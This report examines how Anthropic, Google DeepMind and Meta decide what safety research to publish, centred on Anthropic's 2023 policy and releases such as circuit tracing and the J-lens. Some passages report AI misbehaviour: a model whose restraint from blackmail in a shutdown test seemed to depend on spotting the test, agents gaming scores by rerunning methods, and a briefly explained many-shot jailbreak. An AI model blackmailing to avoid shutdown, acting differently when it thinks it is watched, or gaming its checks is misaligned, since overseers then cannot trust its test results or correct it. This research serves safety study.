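# What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta say about publishing safety research, and what they publish

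## What an AI company can publish, and why it might not

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves how much of their research to publish. Much of what academics, regulators and rival firms know about the most advanced systems comes from papers and reports that the developers chose to release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have given different public accounts of how they choose. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a policy of publishing safety research while generally holding back work that makes models more capable. Google DeepMind describes its safety programme in public, though press reports in 2025 said it had tightened its review of papers. Meta built its research laboratory on open science, but since 2025 it has added review and kept some of its leading models closed.

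### Kinds of release

A company can make its work public in several forms, and they differ a good deal in what they let an outsider do.

- A paper describes a method and its results, so an outsider can judge the reasoning and try to repeat the experiment.
- Code lets an outsider rerun the experiment, look for errors in it and build the method into other software.
- A dataset lets an outsider train or test other systems on the same material, and inspect that material for faults.
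- An evaluation, meaning a set of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers, lets an outsider measure other models on the same scale.
- Model weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, let an outsider run the model, modify it and study its internal workings.
- A system card, the developer's report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards (Google calls its own "model cards"), lets an outsider see what the developer looked for and what it says it found.
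- An incident report, an account of something that went wrong, lets an outsider look for the same fault elsewhere and judge how the company responded.

Outsiders often use a release in ways its makers did not plan. In a 2018 retrospective on its research laboratory, Facebook counted more than a thousand citations of the paper behind fastText, a free tool for sorting text, and mentioned a theatre production that used the tool to pick internet comments for its script. Meta (2026) describes a project at Columbia University that adapted the company's DINO image models to microscope pictures of cells to study rare diseases. The project needed the models' weights, because with only a paper, the Columbia group would have had to train such a model from scratch.

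Hardware limits who can use the largest releases. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta suggested running it at home on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory.

"Open weights" means releasing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. "Open safety research" means publishing safety findings, methods, code or data, whether or not the model studied is released. A company can do either without the other, and whether weights should be open is a separate debate. Some outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, also see things that the public never does. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access to a developer's systems and staff comparable to an employee's.

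### Safety research and capability research

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, to find out whether they do, and to prevent serious misuse. Alignment is the part concerned with whether a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain why it produces its outputs. Anthropic hopes it will allow something like a code review, in which a programmer reads a program for faults instead of only watching it run. This would be useful because a deceptive model might behave well on every test, and the deception could then be found only by examining its internals. Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, or cheaper to train and run.

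Under these definitions, a single finding can count as both safety and capability research. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first round of training, a language model is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user asks. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model is trained on these choices to predict which answers people will like. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. RLHF gave alignment researchers a first practical way to steer a system by human judgement, and a base for methods meant to supervise stronger systems. It also turned language models into assistants that people would pay for, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

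People in the field have long disagreed about whether RLHF was safety research. Critics say that it removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, and that ChatGPT's success then set off a race between large companies. Defenders reply that training on well-written example dialogues would have had much the same commercial effect, that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, and that nobody can study the harder problems of alignment until the simple method works. Anthropic sides with the defenders, arguing that its later safety methods would not have been possible without RLHF. The disagreement depends mainly on what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can test.

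*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". It gives truthfulness as one example, since a model can become more truthful simply by getting more answers right, which is the goal of capability research. The paper therefore recommends that safety researchers aim at narrower targets, such as honesty and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), and report the effect on capability alongside the effect on safety.

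Several research teams have since included such an analysis in their own papers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from specialised human feedback, is motivated by safety but concedes that the work may also add to capability. *SuperHF* (2023), which presents a simpler alternative to RLHF, reports no significant change in capability but warns that an easier method could spread chatbots more widely and so draw more investment into them. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way of reading and controlling a model's internal workings, raises the possibility that developers or countries may race harder if people worry less about deceptive AI. A paper can therefore speed up AI development without making any model more capable. A company that publishes its safety work and withholds its capability work has to decide which papers like these to publish, and reasonable people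 would decide differently.

### Reasons to publish

Publication lets other people find mistakes in a company's research. A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, but an outsider with the method and data can repeat the test without that interest. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) feared that if strict norms kept risky work out of journals and conferences, the research might circulate anyway in a "black market", without the criticism that might have exposed its dangers. But the institute did not think this was a good enough reason to avoid stricter norms.

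A safety method also does more good if competitors use it. Anthropic says part of its purpose is to find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them, which would be hard to do if it kept them secret. But competitors may ignore published methods. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak asked why other laboratories would pay attention to published safety work, and complained that the statement did not discuss this.

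Publishing also helps a company recruit. Researchers build careers on publications, so a company that forbids publishing must offer them something else. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, wrote in Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) that openness was one of the things that first drew her to the company.

Publication can also serve as a warning. Anthropic says that if safe advanced AI turns out to be impossible, its job will be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". Because the company sells AI, sceptics could dismiss its alarm as marketing unless other people could examine the evidence.

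### Reasons to withhold

The most obvious reason not to publish is competition. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how people might misuse AI, noted that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property, for example to avoid being beaten to the next result. Much more money depends on such results now than in 2018.

The reason for withholding research that safety researchers discuss most is that a finding may help someone write malicious software or produce convincing forgeries. But *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains that the same publication can also help people trying to prevent the misuse. Computer security researchers often disclose flaws for that reason, since the software's maker can issue a patch once a flaw is known. The paper concludes that the security benefits of openness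 are probably weaker in AI than in computer security. It takes scientific openness to be mostly good, but leaves the wider benefits out of its argument.

A company may also withhold details to protect its own systems, since a full description of the filter that catches dangerous requests would help people get past it. Lawyers worry that an account of a known fault could be used as evidence in court, and that a published training dataset would show whose writing or personal information the company used.

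A company may avoid publicising the failures of a product it sells to protect its reputation, but it can also damage its reputation by publishing misleading results. In 2025, Meta faced criticism that it had published misleading test scores for its Llama 4 models (Fortune, 2025).

Faster AI progress can be a reason for or against publishing. One reason Facebook gave for openness was that it "allows everyone to make faster progress on AI". Anthropic's reason for not publishing capability research is that it does not want to speed up that progress.

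Companies weigh these considerations in publication review, the internal process for deciding whether, when and in what form a paper may appear. A review can also impose an embargo, a fixed delay between a paper's completion and its permitted release. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of people working in machine learning, found that respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to favour review before publication. But the survey question was about serious discussion of the ethics of publishing. A company's review can also weigh commercial interests, and the survey provides little evidence that respondents would support that.

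Outsiders can't tell whether a paper was blocked because it was dangerous or because it was valuable. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked people who reduce openness to state their reasons publicly, so that others could assess them. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) urged laboratories to try different publication processes and share how they had worked.

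### The three organisations

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had worked on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably with more computation and data, and had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Anthropic says it exists largely because safety research needs access to the most advanced models, which in practice means building them. It admits that safety research might hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. The company sells access to its models under the name Claude.

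DeepMind began in 2010, when many people regarded general AI as science fiction, as its co-founder Demis Hassabis later recalled. Google bought it in 2014, for $500 million according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In a message to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis promised safe and responsible development and called for "greater speed". The merged unit received a new scientific board to oversee its research direction.

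Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), set up the company's AI laboratory, FAIR, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in late 2013. The letters first stood for Facebook AI Research and now stand for Fundamental AI Research. Competition for researchers was already fierce, and Meta says Zuckerberg went in person to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to recruit them. By the laboratory's fifth anniversary, Facebook could cite its habit of publishing "early and often" and its free tools such as PyTorch, which programmers around the world use to build AI systems.

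Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work in mid-2025. He put FAIR, the product teams and a new laboratory for advanced models into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. The memo to staff, which Fortune printed in full, mentioned "personal superintelligence for everyone" but not publishing or open source. Wang reorganised the division again that August (Fortune, 2025). The division makes the Muse models, including the one in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (July 2026). FAIR survived the changes. In the autumn of 2026 it held a summit on open-source AI for science, where it released a faster model for simulating atoms, according to Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026).

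### Philosophies, commitments and what outsiders can see

Most of what these companies say about publishing is a stated philosophy, meaning a general account of what the company values and usually does. A binding commitment, by contrast, names an action and the conditions for it. Outsiders can tell when the company has broken it, and breaking it has consequences that the company cannot simply cancel. Laws and contracts can work like this. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually falls between a philosophy and a binding commitment, because it can be quite specific but the company can rewrite it.

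The wording often shows which kind of statement it is. Anthropic "generally" does not publish capability research, and Facebook released its code and data "where possible". A promise with either qualifier would be hard to break. In the same 2023 statement, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments", but these concerned the development of powerful models and their evaluation by an independent body, not publication.

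Comparing a company's philosophy with its practice requires knowing what it said, what it released, and what outsiders cannot observe. Statements have dates and exact words, and it is unfair to judge a company's conduct in 2022 by something it first wrote in 2023. Releases are easy to count, but a count gives a minor paper the same weight as a major tool. The work outsiders cannot observe is the hardest to assess. Nobody outside Facebook could list the projects for which release was not "possible", and readers cannot tell from a long list of publications what share of the company's research was published. Leaks and former employees' accounts fill in some of this, but they tend to come from people with a grievance or a cause, and they usually describe single episodes.

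## Anthropic's 2023 statement: publish safety work, withhold capability work

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, soon after it began offering its Claude models to customers. Most of the statement describes the company's approach to AI safety and its research at the time. The publication policy takes up a few sentences in a passage that sorts that research into three categories.

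### Three categories of research

- Capabilities research is Anthropic's name for capability research. It includes work that makes language models more efficient, and work that improves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its behaviour.
- Alignment capabilities research develops new ways of training systems to be helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF belongs here, and so does debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.
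- Alignment science examines whether systems are really aligned, how well the training methods work, and whether they will go on working in stronger models. It includes interpretability.

Despite its name, alignment capabilities research is a kind of safety research. Anthropic compares it to a "blue team" building defences, and alignment science to a "red team" looking for holes in them. Some of Anthropic's projects, such as its work on honesty, fall on the border between the two.

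Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tries to be careful about showing what its best models can do, even when it publishes nothing about how they work. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller. The delay probably hurt the company, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and got the attention that an earlier Claude might have had.

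### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic doesn't promise in the statement to publish all of its safety research, or any particular part of it. It gives its motto as "show, don't tell" and says it has focused on releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research". This describes its past practice, and a company could keep up a steady stream while withholding its most valuable results. Anthropic doesn't mention publication in its descriptions of the two alignment categories, so readers have to infer from the sentence about capabilities research that it publishes the rest.

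The statement comes closest to promising to publish safety work where it gives Anthropic's aim, if safety turns out to be difficult but achievable, to "find and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems". But Anthropic could propagate a method by briefing other developers in private, and withholding a safety paper would not contradict anything in the statement. Because the policy on capability work includes the word "generally", an outsider would need something like a long run of published capability papers to show that Anthropic had abandoned the policy.

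### The argument for the policy

Anthropic doesn't argue for the policy in one place, but a reader can reconstruct the argument from different parts of the statement:

1. Some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore need "frontier" models, the most advanced of their time.
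2. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because interpretability and experiments with training require control of the model itself. So an organisation that cares about safety has to build frontier models.
3. Building them involves capability research, which might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.
4. Keeping capability methods private limits this harm, because competitors can't use them.
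5. Publishing safety methods allows every developer to use them.
6. Safety should therefore gain more ground on capability than it would if Anthropic published everything or nothing.

Anthropic says it aims to "differentially accelerate" safety work. This can succeed even if AI progress as a whole doesn't slow down, as long as safety research speeds up by more. The conclusion is only that one publication policy is better than another, so someone could accept it and still think the world would be safer if Anthropic built no frontier models.

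The claim that safety researchers need the newest models is open to dispute. Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder who ran the team that trains its models, discussed it in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said others had objected that existing models already allowed far more safety research than anyone had done, and had asked why the next one was needed. Joseph had earlier cited an Anthropic paper on "many-shot jailbreaking", an attack that overcomes a model's refusals by filling a very long prompt with examples. The safety team could only do this research because Anthropic had models that could read such long prompts. But the attack also depends on that ability, so the advance that let researchers study the problem had helped to create it. The better argument for frontier models is Anthropic's original one, that some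 dangers may not exist in weaker systems.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic slows anyone down by withholding its methods. Anthropic attributes AI progress to training data, computation and improved algorithms, and a publication policy has little effect on how much computation companies buy. It estimated that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mostly from using about 250 times as much computation, and it expected the largest training runs to grow by a factor of about 1,000 over the following five years.

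Still, algorithms matter, and Anthropic thought they had been improving exponentially. Joseph, whose early work at the company was making its models faster, told 80,000 Hours that a gain in speed produces a better model just as extra computation does. The founders' history may be the best argument for keeping capability research private. Their work on scaling laws helped justify the cost of training GPT-3 and, once published, gave every other company a reason to spend more.

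### What the three scenarios imply for publishing

Anthropic says it doesn't know how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, so it plans for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It doesn't give a publication policy for each scenario, but the reasons for publishing differ a good deal between them.

In the optimistic scenario, existing alignment methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, the effects of widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic expects academics and civil society groups to do much of the research on these dangers, and they would need to know what AI systems can do and how people use them. New alignment methods would mostly bring useful applications sooner. Withholding capability research in this scenario would delay the benefits of AI without preventing a catastrophe.

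The policy makes most sense in the intermediate scenario, where a catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it. Another developer's model could cause the catastrophe, and a safety method known only to Anthropic would not make that model safer. If the safety problem is moderately easy, Anthropic expects to make progress by refining its training methods, so those would be the most useful to publish. If it is moderately hard, Anthropic considers interpretability its most promising approach, and tools that examine a model's internals would be more useful to other developers.

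In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. Evidence that safety methods fail would then be far more useful than new methods. Anthropic intends to sound the alarm in this case, so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation is nearly that bad, the company suggests that everyone might concentrate on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. Sounding the alarm would require Anthropic to publish its failed experiments, which a company selling AI has little commercial reason to do. It might also have to demonstrate what its most capable models can do, which it otherwise tries to be careful about. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would choose between these aims.

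Anthropic also warns that the worst scenarios might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes even very hard tests could be safe or only acting safe. Publishing a training method that helped models pass such tests might then spread false confidence. Anthropic says it should always assume that it may be in a pessimistic scenario unless it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. That seems a good reason to publish failures early, but the company didn't specify what evidence would be sufficient or who would decide to raise the alarm.

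Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he wanted any call for a pause to rest on evaluations showing that a model had catastrophically dangerous abilities. Anthropic would also describe its attempts to make the model safe, present the tests those attempts had failed, and recommend that other companies pause too. He thought Anthropic would have to be "strategic" about how it made this case to governments and other companies. Even an alarm might therefore leave some evidence unpublished.

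### Sorting four projects

Anthropic explicitly counts research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, so its policy is to withhold a faster training method. Such a method might also let a university train larger models for its own safety research, but the statement contains no exception for that.

Constitutional AI is harder to classify. In this method, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. An AI system then makes many of the comparisons between answers that people make in RLHF. Anthropic lists the method under alignment capabilities, and published it. But elsewhere in the same statement, Anthropic mentions Constitutional AI's reduced dependence on human feedback as an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research. A method that saves human labour in training shares a feature with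 capability research. Anthropic seems to have classified Constitutional AI by its purpose, making models behave well, rather than by all its effects.

Interpretability methods belong to alignment science, which Anthropic publishes, but they can also indirectly improve capabilities. Anthropic reports that its researchers found a mechanism that seems to account for a significant part of "in-context learning", a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Someone who knows how a model does this may be able to design one that does it better or with less computation. In 2023, researchers at Stanford presented Hyena, a model design meant to handle long texts with much less computation, and credited interpretability research with making it possible. A reviewer at Anthropic could have anticipated this only by guessing how model designers elsewhere might use a paper about how existing models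 work.

A test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, also belongs to alignment science. But the questions and correct answers could themselves be dangerous, and a high score would draw attention to what the newest model can do. Anthropic says it will deliberately train traits such as deception into small models for study, and doesn't plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. That makes the experiment less dangerous to run but doesn't determine what to publish afterwards. The three categories alone don't determine that either, but common sense suggests publishing the method and a summary of the results while keeping the most dangerous questions private.

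The statement's largest gap concerns alignment methods that also improve products. Suppose Anthropic finds a way to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming more willing to help with harmful ones. This would be alignment research, but it would also please customers and might attract more investment into AI. Anthropic acknowledges that alignment methods are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable", but doesn't say how much a method would have to speed up AI before the company would withhold it.

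Anthropic answers concerns about commercially useful safety work mainly by defending RLHF. It argues that its later safety methods depended on RLHF, and that such work makes AI systems more honest and easier to correct, and so more useful as assistants in alignment research. It also hopes that developers will invest more in safety once they see that alignment makes their models more valuable. These are good reasons to call RLHF safety research, but weaker reasons to publish the next method like it. Anthropic could build on a method, and use the better-behaved models it produced, without telling anyone how it worked. Only the hope of influencing other developers requires them to learn of the result, and Anthropic might be able to show them that a method made its models more valuable without revealing the method itself.

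Readers raised this problem soon after the statement appeared. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company doesn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish. The approach he described is more sensible than a strict rule based on the three categories, but it makes the policy harder to check.

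### Incentives, adoption and the move to the frontier

Matuschak complained that Anthropic had said nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, or of the company itself. He expected all of them to face enormous pressure to accelerate, and wanted to know why they would resist it. A company with no interest in safety would also keep its capability research private, to protect its trade secrets, so outsiders learn little about Anthropic's motives from the papers it withholds. They learn more when it publishes safety methods that its competitors would otherwise have had to pay to develop.

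*On closed door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies could be tempted into "safety hoarding", or withholding safety research, because safety and reliability are selling points, especially to corporate customers. It also says that more innocent explanations, such as a lack of time or results too minor to write up, probably account for most unpublished safety research today.

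The essay reports conversations with two unnamed Anthropic researchers. In late 2023, one said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though not to publish everything. The other, asked more recently, said that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of preparing it. The essay describes an overall impression that commercial cost counted in these decisions, but less than the benefits of publishing. If the 2023 account is right, Anthropic's internal policy went further than its public statement, which doesn't discuss publishing at a commercial loss. The evidence is weak, however, because both researchers work for Anthropic and readers can't ask them which papers they had in mind.

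Matuschak's other question, why rival laboratories would take notice of published safety work, also came up in the 80,000 Hours interview. Wiblin asked whether good safety techniques might get stuck at Anthropic while other companies built the most capable models without them. Joseph hoped that regulation, or the companies' own safety policies, would give competitors a strong incentive to adopt better methods. He said Anthropic could also try to set an example, but that it was "hard to be accountable for what other places do". This is a fair answer, but it means the benefits of publishing depend partly on laws and policies that Anthropic doesn't control.

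Competitors are most likely to adopt a safety method voluntarily if it improves their products, as RLHF did, but such a method is also more likely to speed up the race. A method that costs money and earns none would speed it up less, but rivals may ignore it until someone requires them to use it. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for methods that competitors would want for reasons other than better performance, such as avoiding an embarrassing failure.

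Anthropic's position in the industry has also changed since it held Claude back in 2022. In 2024, Joseph told 80,000 Hours that Claude 3 was slightly better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before. He recalled that when problems arose before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, the largest version, one of Anthropic's safety leads and most of his team spent two weeks on critical research for it. Joseph found this reassuring because it showed him that the safety researchers also thought it critical to stay at the frontier. When Wiblin asked on Twitter for people's biggest reservations about Anthropic's safety framework and others like it, one respondent accused the company of breaking earlier, less formal commitments not to push the frontier forward.

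In the 2023 statement, Anthropic makes no such commitment and warns against safety researchers working only with models far behind the frontier. But selling a leading model weakens its argument for withholding research. Competitors had little to learn from or respond to while Anthropic kept its best model private, but once it sells a leading model, they can see what is possible and hurry to match it without reading any of its papers. Keeping the methods private still denies them a useful shortcut, but the product alone can intensify the race.

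Joseph also told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't think of safety and capability as separate efforts racing each other, because they are "really intertwined". If he is right, it is hard to tell whether a given paper helps safety more than capability, and even harder to tell whether the policy as a whole has worked.

### Later statements, 2024 to 2026

Joseph described the policy more simply than the 2023 statement did. "We publish our safety research," he told 80,000 Hours, adding that the company gave as much detail as it could so that others could reproduce the work. Olah and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, have made similar remarks on podcasts. Taken literally, these claims go beyond the 2023 text and are hard to reconcile with Olah's account of a case-by-case review, but remarks in an interview are not a formal commitment.

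Joseph said that when Anthropic's interpretability team published a paper on one of the company's commercial models, it left out details of how Anthropic had built the model. Other researchers could try the method on their own models but couldn't reproduce the findings about Anthropic's, so they had to take those results largely on trust. This closely follows the 2023 policy, since Anthropic published the safety method but withheld details of the product.

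Anthropic has since withheld information from safety documents too, for further reasons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes protections against people using its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The public version is redacted, and the internal version has more detail on proprietary company information, matters that could help attackers, and analyses the company was still refining. In 2023, Anthropic said it didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Commercial confidentiality is a different reason, and here it limited what the public could read about safety.

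In the 2026 version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to publishing "Risk Reports" online. It will redact parts of these too, for example to protect its training methods and the organisations it works with. Keeping training methods private is consistent with the 2023 policy. The commitment to publish a specified kind of safety document is new, though it covers the company's risk assessments and not its safety research in general.

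At the end of July 2026, the 2023 statement was still on Anthropic's website under its original date, with no note of any changes. In it, Anthropic still explains that it released Claude once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. Below the text is a link to the launch of Claude Opus 5.

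## What Anthropic has released and what it has kept back

Anthropic's public record roughly fits its 2023 policy, with plenty of safety research and little about how it builds Claude. The company has published long papers on Claude's internal workings and released code that other researchers use, but nobody outside the company can download Claude or read a full account of its training. It is harder to predict from the policy whether Anthropic will publish research that has both safety and commercial uses.

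### Where the research appears

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research as long articles with interactive diagrams on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread. It publishes other alignment research on its *Alignment Science Blog*. In one recent study there, teams of AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned. Anthropic also released a trial version of a formal argument about the risks from misaligned models on the blog, "in the spirit of showing our work". It posts shorter summaries for general readers on its main website.

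Anthropic runs all of these sites, so it can publish a paper there without passing a journal's peer review. For one large paper in 2026, it instead invited outside experts to write commentaries, which it published alongside the paper.

Anthropic also shares code and data. In 2022 it released a dataset of human comparisons for use in RLHF. It has also released *headvis*, a tool for viewing one component of a language model. Outsiders can copy this "reference implementation", but Anthropic doesn't maintain it.

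Several of the most reusable releases came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and mentors people doing safety research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) released an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models by training them further. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) released code for agents that look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

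### Circuit tracing

In early 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. The individual units in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a "cross-layer transcoder", to imitate part of the model's computation using units that more often match a recognisable concept. They could then draw an "attribution graph" of the concepts that contributed to an answer. When they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a step for Texas before the answer, Austin.

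Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for drawing these graphs for popular open-weight models. Anthropic Fellows led the project, working with Decode Research. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts the tool, so people can use it without installing anything. Anthropic cautions that the graphs reveal a model's steps only "partially".

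Outside researchers can use open-weight models to test whether circuit tracing works in general. They cannot check Anthropic's findings about Claude, because building the transcoder and the graph requires access to Claude's internal activity.

*Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) reports that by August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations had written a joint post on the state of circuit tracing. This partly answers Matuschak's question about why rival laboratories would pay attention to published safety work. But it shows only that their interpretability researchers were interested, and a company can employ such researchers without changing how it builds its products.

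### A "workspace" inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which parts of its internal activity a model can put into words. The title refers to global workspace theory, the idea in neuroscience that people become conscious of information when it enters a small shared store that many specialised brain processes can use.

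A language model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates the list, and the final version determines the next word. The researchers calculated how a small change to the list at one layer would alter the final list, both at that position and at later ones. They averaged the answer over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t′ ≥ t

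Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t. J_ℓ is a table of how strongly each number in the final list responds to each number at layer ℓ. Such a table is called a Jacobian, so the researchers named their tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They multiply the model's current activity by J_ℓ, then apply the model's normal procedure for scoring words. This produces a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes the peculiarities of any single prompt.

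Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers then tested whether these patterns mattered more than the rest of the model's internal representation of a concept. They separated the part that the lens could read, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, from the remainder. Swapping the readable part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same strength. This is good evidence that what the model reports depends on a small part of its internal activity.

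*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes a staged test that produced the paper's most important result for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. By publishing this, Anthropic gave outsiders a reason to doubt good results in its own safety tests.

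Anthropic released code for the main methods under a licence that allows free reuse. Neuronpedia (2026) offers the lens for 12 models, including versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. *jspace-lenses* fitted a lens to a small DeepSeek model overnight on a laptop, using 40 prompts. As with circuit tracing, nobody can calculate the lens for Claude without its weights.

Attempts to repeat the findings on other models have had mixed results. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt by an author who had checked the code against Anthropic's. GPT-2 is a small model from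 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues found that at least one of the effects they studied tended to be stronger in larger models. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the findings about Claude, though replicating them on another model would not confirm them for Claude.

The outside commentary also improved the paper before it appeared. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, discussed a draft with Anthropic in late May and early June. They pointed out that the draft hadn't shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that their theory predicts. Partly in response, Anthropic ran further analyses and found something closer to that pattern. The commentators still list important differences between Claude and a human brain.

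### AI agents that correct other models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct known faults in a model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). The agents worked on small open-weight models from other developers, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

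For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote up a proposed method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

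(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each fault and rejected methods that badly damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. In most of those cases, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

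For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to devise methods. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates success.

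Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage look larger than it was. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic describes the agents' best method as only "20% better" than the best human proposal.

The summary also describes the improvements as coming "without degrading capabilities". In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Their check would have missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They say it rules out a collapse in ability but can't certify that ability is unchanged. Readers can correct the summary only because Anthropic also published the full paper.

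This is the easiest of the three projects to repeat without Claude's weights. Anthropic released the software that runs the agents, and anyone can download the small models. An outsider would still have to pay roughly $4 an hour per agent for access to Claude, and would need Anthropic to keep offering the same version.

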